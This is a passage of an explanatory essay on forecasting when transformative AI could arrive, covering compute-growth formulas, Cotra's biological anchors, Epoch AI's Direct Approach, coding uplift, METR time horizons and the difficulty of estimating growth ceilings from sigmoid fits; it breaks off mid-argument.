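# Forecasting when transformative AI could arrive if the limits to scaling are unknown

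## What a timeline forecast consists of and where limits enter it

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of capability or have a defined effect on the world. Governments, companies and research funders use them to judge how soon they have to prepare. Most quantitative forecasts rest on the observation that, for more than a decade, developers have built stronger systems by training neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules) with more computing power, more data and better methods. All three inputs have grown exponentially, and a forecaster can extend those trends to estimate a date. But no physical or economic quantity grows exponentially forever, and nobody knows at what level computing power, data or algorithmic improvement will stop growing or grow more slowly.

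### The quantities involved

Most of these forecasts concern the arrival of *transformative AI*. Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because the definition covers only the AI's effects, a collection of specialised programs could meet it even if none of them was *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that matches a human across the board. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

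*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, sets the threshold for transformative AI at the first year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. A jump of the same size in world energy consumption would also count, as would a fall in the human population below one billion. Gross world product is now roughly $110 trillion, so it would have to exceed $143 trillion a year later to meet the threshold. At an ordinary 3% growth rate, that increase would take nine years. In practice, each forecaster replaces transformative AI with some narrower *milestone* that is easier to observe.

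*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For example, 30,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The largest training runs have probably passed that mark, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP is an increase of three orders of magnitude.

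*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a result that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 10²⁵ the year after that. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If a laboratory trains a model in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2023, the accumulated gain is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and the run's effective compute is 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2023 terms. The same run is only 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 terms, so comparing figures from these two base years without converting them gives an error of a factor of 27.

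While compute measures what goes into an AI system, the most common measure of what the system can do is its *time horizon*. The standard reference is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR keeps up to date. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they finish. GPT-5 also could not reliably do every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

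METR regards values of this measure above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. How far the measure carries over to ordinary work is also disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On those tasks, the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly over four recent months than an extension of METR's curve would predict.

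### Three questions and one formula

Forecasters who work from compute have to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires, how fast effective compute is growing, and how long that growth will last. The parameters in Epoch AI's essay are the training compute that transformative AI requires, growth rates for spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, and a maximum for spending, set at some large fraction of world product. The limit in that model is the cap on spending, while hardware and algorithms continue to improve at roughly their past rates.

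If growth does last, the date follows from a division:

**years to arrival = (R − E) / g**

Here R is the *requirement* and E is the present level, both expressed as powers of ten, and g is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. The formula holds only while g stays constant.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI), provides a figure for g by multiplying three trends. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, although other estimates range from twofold to sixfold. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. Effective compute therefore grows by about one order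 of magnitude a year, so g is about 1.

Hardware contributes 0.18 orders of magnitude of growth a year, investment 0.40 and algorithms 0.48. The hardware trend has the longest record, and Genewein and colleagues also regard it as perhaps the least uncertain, but it supplies about a sixth of the total. The rest comes from investors' willingness to spend two and a half times as much each year and from new research ideas.

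Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainties in the three factors compound, so that the true rate could be much larger or smaller. A little arithmetic shows by how much. If the true value of each factor is 20% below the estimate, the combined rate is about 5.8-fold a year; if each is 20% above it, the combined rate is about 19-fold. Over ten years those two rates lead to totals that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. (Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, so this is close to the worst case for errors of that size.)

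Epoch AI's essay centres the requirement on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. This is an old, personal estimate, used here only to illustrate the formula. With R = 32, E = 27.4 for the 2026 run above, and g = 1, the milestone is 4.6 years away. It is 7.6 years away if the requirement is three orders of magnitude higher, and 1.6 years away if it is three orders lower. A thousandfold error in the requirement therefore shifts the date by three years, as long as growth continues at tenfold a year.

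The same division works for a capability measure, with doublings in place of factors of ten. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, give a doubling time for the time horizon of about seven months over 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace since. Growing from the present 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about two years at the seven-month pace. The present level is itself uncertain. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Yet a 55% error in the starting point shifts the date by less than five months. The date is more sensitive to a change in g.

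### What "the limit" can mean

And g will change. Sarma and colleagues, using figures from 2025, estimate that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. If that sum grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed world economic output in under seven years. So at least one of the three factors must fall, and the forecaster has to say what happens then. "The limit to scaling" can mean any of three situations, which have very different consequences for the date.

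In one case, the input cannot grow past a *ceiling* that is below the requirement, so the milestone never comes by this route. The formula still returns a number if someone enters the current growth rate, but that number is meaningless. Another route may exist, such as a new kind of algorithm to which the requirement doesn't apply. Genewein and colleagues think developers are likely to turn to such new approaches precisely when the current one stops improving, but also consider them nearly impossible to predict.

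A ceiling may also lie just above the requirement. It can still delay the milestone, because growth usually slows before reaching a ceiling. If effective compute instead grew at full speed all the way to the ceiling, the milestone would arrive on time. Suppose that the yearly gain, in orders of magnitude, starts at 1 and shrinks in proportion to the distance left to the ceiling. With the same starting level of 10²⁷·⁴ and the same requirement of 10³², the waiting time depends on the ceiling as follows.

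| Ceiling on effective compute (FLOP, 2023 terms) | Years until 10³² |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 5.7 |
| 10³³ | 9.6 |
| 10³²·¹ | 18 |
| 10³¹·⁹ | Never |

The last two ceilings differ by a factor of 1.6. No one can estimate a ceiling or a requirement that precisely, so a forecaster who believes the ceiling is close to the requirement cannot justify a narrow range of dates.

Then there is the *slowdown point*, a level beyond which growth continues at a much lower rate. Here the milestone does come, but late. If the rate is g₁ for the first s years and g₂ after that, the waiting time becomes

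**years to arrival = s + (R − E − g₁s) / g₂**

If investment levels off after two years while hardware and algorithms improve as before, the rate drops from tenfold to 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude, and the wait lengthens from 4.6 years to 6. If algorithms stop improving at the same time, hardware alone adds 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, and the wait is almost 17 years. At that rate, a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast by 17 years instead of three.

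Slower growth in compute may also slow algorithmic progress, because developers use compute to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this link in their model and apply it to OpenAI's projection of its compute. In one of their results, which involves no ceiling, AI systems complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest.

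Progress in other technologies has stalled or slowed. Bengio and colleagues, in scenarios for 2030 drawn up with the OECD, note that the speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, a practical ceiling. The discovery of antibiotics flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s, then slowed as researchers exhausted what the existing methods could find. The four scenarios for AI are a stall, a slowdown, continued progress and accelerating progress, and Bengio and colleagues treat all of them as plausible.

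### Why the end of growth is so hard to date

Forecasters can measure growth rates from past data. The requirement for transformative AI is much harder to pin down, but evidence about it accumulates as systems improve and people see which tasks they still fail. A limit that is far away has almost no effect on the data. Growth towards a ceiling is usually modelled with a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve. On the most common sigmoid, the logistic, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of the rate it would have without a ceiling. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting such a curve to time horizons, because the early part looks exponential and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

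The growth that forecasters observe is also a net figure. Genewein and colleagues describe forces that speed up research, including AI's own contribution to it, and an opposing force that slows it, the rising effort each further advance requires. A steady trend is equally compatible with both sides being weak or both being strong. If both are strong, a small shift in the balance could change the trend abruptly.

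Engineers can also look for obstacles directly, by counting power stations, chip factories and stocks of text. Bengio and colleagues report forecasts that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. These forecasts are useful, but they cover 2.1 orders of magnitude of growth and do not show where the barrier beyond that lies. Growth on that scale also depends on whether investors will pay for all of it, which they have not yet decided. Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably predict where diminishing returns will set in.

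Forecasters face *deep uncertainty*, which RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines as a state in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the best model or the likelihood of future events. Two people betting on a die do not know how it will fall, but they agree that each face has a one in six chance. Two forecasters may put the chance of a ceiling below the requirement at 5% and at 60%, and there is no series of earlier cases to show that either is wrong. The forecaster who says 5% can still name a median arrival date, but the one who says 60% cannot, because that forecast gives transformative AI less than an even chance of ever arriving by this route.

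Published forecasts vary about as widely as this would suggest. The review by Sarma and colleagues reports that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets and compute-based models centre on the 2030s. It also cites a large survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

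## Choosing a milestone and estimating what it requires

The last two medians, 2047 and 2116, come from the same survey and are 69 years apart, although their milestones sound similar. A forecaster therefore has to choose a milestone before estimating anything else, and the main forecasting models use very different ones. One requires an AI model that would speed up economic growth tenfold, and another requires AI scientific writing that experts cannot tell from human work. A third requires only an *automated coder*, a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. That could happen years before world output changes noticeably.

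After choosing a milestone, forecasters can estimate what it requires in two ways. Some base the estimate on something outside AI, usually the human brain, and express it in FLOP. Others choose something they can already measure in AI systems and judge how high it has to rise.

### The biological anchors

The best-known estimate of the first kind is by Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy. Her milestone is a single trained model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. Nobody has trained such a model, so she looked at how much computation went into making the human brain, the only system known to produce general intelligence. That amount can be estimated in different ways, and she gave six estimates, which she called anchors.

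Two of the anchors can be estimated mostly by multiplication. Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. A person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, which makes 10²⁴ FLOP. Machine learning needs far more examples than people do, so she multiplied this by 1,000 to get 10²⁷ FLOP for the *lifetime anchor*. The *evolution anchor* counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP a second, as a nematode worm might, over 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

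The three *neural network anchors* carry most of the weight. They start from a model that uses ten times as much computation per second as the brain, to allow for clumsier engineering, and work out what it would cost to train:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training sets, and K × P^α is the number of examples needed to set them. H, the *effective horizon length*, is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

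Cotra's central values are 10¹⁶ for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P, and a worked example uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. The model then needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example takes a subjective year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to her median of 10³⁸ for long horizons. If each takes half a minute, the total is a million times smaller.

Cotra considered every value of H from one second to several years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The argument for long horizons is that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so training may need feedback on a similar timescale. But developers can reward a model for steps that people judge promising, without waiting for the outcome. They can also break long tasks into short ones,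 and some skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones without such help. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20.

If a task mixes horizons, the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, that the technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. He thinks it errs towards requiring too much compute.

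The sixth answer, the *genome anchor*, keeps the long horizons but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra was sceptical because, if so few parameters were enough, training a model to master new video games as quickly as a person would have cost a few million dollars in 2020, yet nobody had managed it.

Before combining the anchors, Cotra adjusted them using evidence from AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train and was not transformative, so she set the probability of any requirement below that level to about zero. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher levels. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. The same adjustment would remove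 much more today. After six years in which algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is already above that median.

### From a requirement to a date

The fourth part of the report turns these requirements into dates by estimating when someone could afford to meet them. In this forecast, computation gets cheaper, spending grows and algorithms improve, each up to a limit. According to Epoch AI's summary, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after improving by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years or so, up to a maximum improvement that differs by anchor.

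The table lists the anchors, their weights and these maxima. The last column gives a rough calculation of the year when each median becomes affordable. The calculation starts from the report's 2025 figures, which are $1 billion for the largest training run and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and assumes that growth stops abruptly at each ceiling.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Largest gain from algorithms | Affordable in about |
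|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 100-fold | 2029 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 100-fold | 2037 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 100,000-fold | 2078 |
| None of the six suffices | 10% | Higher | – | Not this century |

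The ceilings don't change the dates in the first two rows, because spending does not reach 1% of GDP until about 2042. Further down the table, removing them would make the long-horizon median affordable around 2052 instead of 2063, and the evolution median around 2059 instead of 2078. A forecaster therefore needs to account for the limits to scaling only if they believe the requirement is high.

The 10% in the bottom row is Cotra's probability that no amount of compute up to the evolution anchor would be enough with 2020 algorithms. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%, because machines had already matched animals at recognising objects with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used, and few experts had ever considered a training run of 10⁴¹ FLOP. When calculating dates, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100 in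 this case. The 10% is therefore a single estimate of the chance that scaling reaches a limit below what transformative AI requires.

Combining all the distributions gives a 10% chance by 2031, a median of 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, and in August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, as Hadshar recounts in an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute. A later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with foreseeing the AI boom but argues that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, because effective compute has grown faster than Cotra assumed.

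### How much the report narrows the uncertainty

Matthew Barnett admired Ajeya Cotra's draft report but doubted that it should change many minds. The report gives non-negligible probability to compute requirements anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, but it uses single-number forecasts for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, as Barnett points out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Its median of 2052 and the spread around it therefore leave out uncertainty about those three inputs. Barnett expected advanced AI in very roughly 10 to 100 years before he read the report, and his view was much the same afterwards.

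He also considered the hardware forecast too optimistic. Prices had halved about every 3.5 years in the preceding decade, and he saw only a 20% chance that the trend would speed up robustly within 20 years and stay fast for another 30. Changing the halving time from 2.5 years to 3.5 in the rough calculation above delays the dates in the short-horizon and long-horizon rows by about 1 year and 13 years, respectively.

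A reader of the comment replied that Barnett's main point supports earlier dates as well as later ones, because extra uncertainty adds probability at both ends of the distribution. That is correct, so the objection is harder to use as a reason for calm. If all three growth rates might be higher than Cotra assumed, the chance of arrival by 2030 rises.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. A person who thought that AI was centuries away has to explain why a training run on the scale of evolution would fail, or why nobody will ever be able to afford one. The report changes little for someone who already expected AI this century. Even the bound depends on the ceilings, because the evolution anchor becomes affordable only if hardware prices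 improve by almost the full six orders of magnitude.

### An upper bound from scaling laws

Barnett went on to develop an alternative with Tamay Besiroglu, which Epoch AI named the Direct Approach. It dispenses with the brain and starts from *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict how a language model's errors shrink as it grows. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, published in 2023, uses this one:

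**L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28**

L is the model's average error in predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word), N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms add up to the model's excess error, which measures how far its writing differs from human writing and determines how much of it a judge must read to detect the difference. If the excess error falls to a tenth of its previous value, an ideal judge needs ten times as much text.

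The forecaster then chooses a length of text over which the language model should pass for a human expert. Epoch AI had scientific papers in mind and used an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Human judges are less perceptive than ideal ones, so the forecaster also estimates how many times more text they need. This slowdown factor has a median of 53. Epoch AI called it perhaps the most subjective number in the forecasting model, because nobody yet had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell real texts from generated ones.

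This approach yields an upper bound. A model that can write papers experts cannot tell from real ones can presumably do much of the reasoning behind them, but developers may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating every feature of human writing. Epoch AI therefore lowered the estimate, keeping only five sevenths (another judgement) of its distance on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. For example, a bound of 10³² FLOP becomes an estimate of 10³⁰.

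The formula leaves the requirement about as uncertain as nematode counts do, although it looks far more exact. If developers divide compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, the excess error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about three million times as much compute. The two ends of Epoch AI's range for text length differ by a factor of 111, which corresponds to 13 orders of magnitude of compute, or between nine and ten after the shrinking. Epoch AI also warned that researchers had fitted the scaling law to internet text, not scientific papers.

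Epoch AI drew every growth input from a distribution, as Barnett had asked Cotra to do, including the limits on spending and algorithmic progress. It capped the cost of the largest training run at a share of gross world product, with an 80% range from about 0.014% to 1.5%, and the total gain from algorithms at a median of about five orders of magnitude. The resulting forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a 50% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084.

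That median is 23 years earlier than Cotra's. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about algorithmic progress rather than from the requirement. The Direct Approach starts with progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, based on the record in computer vision, whereas Cotra's halving times of two to three years correspond to 0.10 to 0.15. The first of the three dates has passed without transformative AI, but this had a 90% chance under the model, so it is little evidence either way.

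### Anchors on measured capability

Later forecasters kept using Cotra's requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's work on forecasting AI development, lists two models that adopted the requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. Both models inherited its uncertainty of some 20 orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project's own 2026 model relies on the second kind of anchor. It uses three quantities observable now: the time horizon, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and the revenue of AI companies.

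The programmers' speed-up makes the simplest example. *Coding uplift* is the number of times more coding work a company's engineers get done with AI than they would without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI contributes nothing, so the part that can grow exponentially is the excess over 1. If U₀ is the present uplift, U is the uplift at which the milestone arrives and d is the doubling time of the excess, then

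**months to arrival = d × log₂((U − 1) / (U₀ − 1))**

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives medians of 2 for the present uplift, 20 for the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and five months for the doubling time of the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months.

| Present uplift | Uplift required | Doublings | Months |
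|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4.2 | 21 |
| 2 | 32 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 8.9 | 44 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds only four months. The present level matters more, and it is hard to measure because companies seldom make some of their programmers work without AI for comparison, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. If the true gain today is 4% instead of 100%, the wait more than doubles. If AI does not yet speed programmers up at all, the formula gives no answer. The doubling time is even harder to establish, because it takes several trustworthy measurements of uplift at different dates. The wait is directly proportional to the doubling time, so if that is ten months instead of five, the first row becomes 42 months.

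(The project's full model also lets AI speed up AI research, which would shorten the later doublings.)

This method has the advantage of needing little information about distant limits, whereas a forecaster who uses Cotra's long-horizon anchor has to predict what chips and algorithms will be like in 2060. Bengio and colleagues report forecasts of compute growing up to 125-fold by 2030 before any hard limit, which covers all three rows of the table. The calculation still assumes that investors pay for that growth and that uplift keeps responding to it as before.

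### Whether the anchor measures the milestone

A benchmark score is a convenient milestone, but nobody knows whether reaching any particular score would be enough to make a model transformative. Enough FLOP to match evolution would probably suffice, whatever else one thinks of that estimate.

The difficulty with time horizons is choosing the length. The milestone could be a working month, a year or a decade. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every seven months, the wait for each is as follows.

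| Time horizon required | Working hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 2.0 |
| One year | 2,000 | 4.1 |
| Ten years | 20,000 | 6.0 |

Even a 120-fold disagreement about the required length moves the date by only four years, as long as the pace holds. But it is unclear whether any finite time horizon is equivalent to full automation. People have no obvious limit to theirs, because someone who can plan, notice mistakes and correct them can carry on with a project for as long as it lasts. An AI system with those skills might handle tasks of nearly any length. In that case the time horizon would rise sharply at some point, and the exponential trend would give too late a date. It is just as possible that the trend gives too early a date. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear goal, and a system could finish year-long problems of that kind and still fail at jobs in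 which the goal changes, the information is in other people's heads and nobody scores the result. The debate over Cotra's effective horizon length is also about whether long tasks are many short ones in sequence or need something that can't be learned from short ones.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, who has written on AI and economic growth for Epoch AI, extends the second worry to the whole economy. He argues that benchmark trends are a misleading guide to when AI will automate work in general. Benchmark tasks have to be fully specified and easy to mark. Developers can also train systems most easily on such tasks, so scores rise faster than the ability to do the rest of a job. On this view, a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still expect transformative AI decades too early. The argument is strongest against forecasts that go directly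 from software tasks to the world economy, and weakest against forecasts of an automated coder.

The usual reply is to look at revenue. Customers pay for AI because it is useful in their actual work, including the parts that benchmarks leave out, and the revenue of the leading AI companies has grown several-fold within a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies together earn $100 billion a year, and that AI able to do a large part of all paid work would earn $10 trillion, about a tenth of the present gross world product. Revenue would reach that level in 4.2 years if it tripled every year, in 11 years if it grew by half each year, and in 20 years if growth averaged only 26% a year.

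Erdil's position therefore requires revenue growth to slow sharply, and there are ordinary reasons to expect that. Some of the current growth comes from customers who are only now adopting abilities that AI systems already had, and this growth will end once most of them have signed up. Sales may also depend heavily on a few occupations, especially programming, where benchmarks most closely resemble real work. Revenue would then climb steeply until AI had taken over most of that market, and slow down when the next customers wanted something harder. On the other hand, companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so revenue could lag well behind what AI systems can do. Revenue figures for each occupation would help to decide between these explanations. If spending on AI grew as fast in work that is hard to specify and check as it does in programming, Erdil's case would be much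 weaker.

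## What past growth can and cannot show about a ceiling

Erdil's forecast depends on a slowdown that has not yet appeared in the revenue figures. It would help to know whether a quantity that is still growing fast already carries some sign of where it will stop. Usually it doesn't, and the equation of the logistic curve makes clear why:

**y′ = k · y · (1 − y/L)**

Here y is the quantity that grows, such as a time horizon, y′ is its speed of growth, k is the rate at which it would grow without a ceiling, and L is the ceiling. The bracket is the *damping term*. It is almost 1 while y is small, so the curve starts out as an ordinary exponential, and it shrinks to 0 as y approaches L. Growth is 10% slower than it would be without a ceiling when y reaches 10% of L, and 50% slower when y reaches half of L. This halfway point is the inflection point, after which y increases by less each month than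 the month before.

Suppose a time horizon initially doubles every four months. At 1% of its ceiling, the doubling time is about a day longer, and at 10% it is 13 days longer. From there, undamped exponential growth would reach the ceiling in another 13 months. A forecaster therefore has about a year to detect a two-week change in the doubling time, using measurements that may each be wrong by a factor of two.

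### Why early data do not determine the ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examines fitting sigmoid curves to a process that is still under way. Data from before the inflection point give a good estimate of the growth rate, k, but almost no information about the ceiling, L. The reverse is true of data from after the inflection point.

Perfect measurements would seem to solve the problem. A logistic curve has three unknowns (k, L and the date of the inflection point), and three exact readings determine them all. But this works only if the growth really is logistic, which means that resistance builds up evenly from the start. Nothing guarantees that. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which a different function takes the place of the bracket:

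**H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)**

This function stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line to 0, so growth is purely exponential up to the halfway point. If time horizons grew this way, a trend with a ceiling of 100 hours and a trend with a ceiling of 10,000 hours would follow the same path up to 50 hours. We could not tell them apart below that level, even with an infinite number of exact measurements.

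The function is artificial, but real growth can behave the same way when different obstacles govern its early and late stages. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an infection in two groups, one with 10% of the population and one with 90%. Two quite different assumptions about immunity and incubation produced the same case numbers for 18 days, then widely different ones. New products also spread through groups, with the first sales going to enthusiasts. If programmers are the enthusiasts for AI, we can learn little from revenue so far about the ceiling on sales to everyone else.

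People who fit a sigmoid anyway tend to make the same two errors. They place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast, and their estimate of the ceiling is biased towards twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Other forecasters kept announcing an imminent world peak for decades while production rose. They had plenty of data, and they were right that the amount of oil is finite. The COVID-19 forecasts failed faster. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections in total. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote a year later, the count was already at least ten times that total.

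They advise reading a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, or as an upper bound if resistance is strong at first and then eases off. Knowledge from outside the data helps more. In one of their simulations, they drew five noisy readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates averaged 0.88 when they also had to infer the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it in advance, although any single estimate could be much further off.

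Sometimes the ceiling can be worked out directly from what slows the growth. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a forum post that preceded the paper, points out that a disease cannot infect more people than there are, so the total is limited even when nobody can predict when the epidemic will start to slow. For AI, the closest equivalents to population size are the number of chips, the number of power stations and the amount of text.

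### How firm the time-horizon record is

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizons the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The readings below are from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

| System | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
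|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Doubling times appear to have shortened. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on METR's larger 2026 task set, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At those rates, the doubling time fell from between seven and eight months to under four.

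But the last reading is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 was eight months if the true value is 5 hours, and six weeks if it is 66 hours. No one can detect a 10% slowdown in data this imprecise, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration may be real or a statistical artefact.

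The uncertainty comes from how METR measures time horizons. METR needs some tasks that a system can do and others that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Most repeat runs add little information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

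METR's most recent reading, from May 2026, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter from that month. METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours. If the reading is accurate, the rise from 12 hours to 16 in three months would mean that the doubling time had lengthened to seven months. However, a series that reaches the top of its scale flattens like a sigmoid even if the systems keep improving as fast as before.

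Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, who were not a representative sample. The second objection matters less for the growth rate of time horizons than for their length. If everyone METR timed was twice as slow as typical professionals, correcting for this would halve every time horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, which is possible because long tasks are the hardest to time. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

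### A predicted plateau and the readings that followed

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. The paper fits a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 systems that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point is 6 June 2025, so on this curve the slowdown had already begun.

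They also fitted a model with two parts. Since o1, developers have trained many systems to reason through a problem in writing before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

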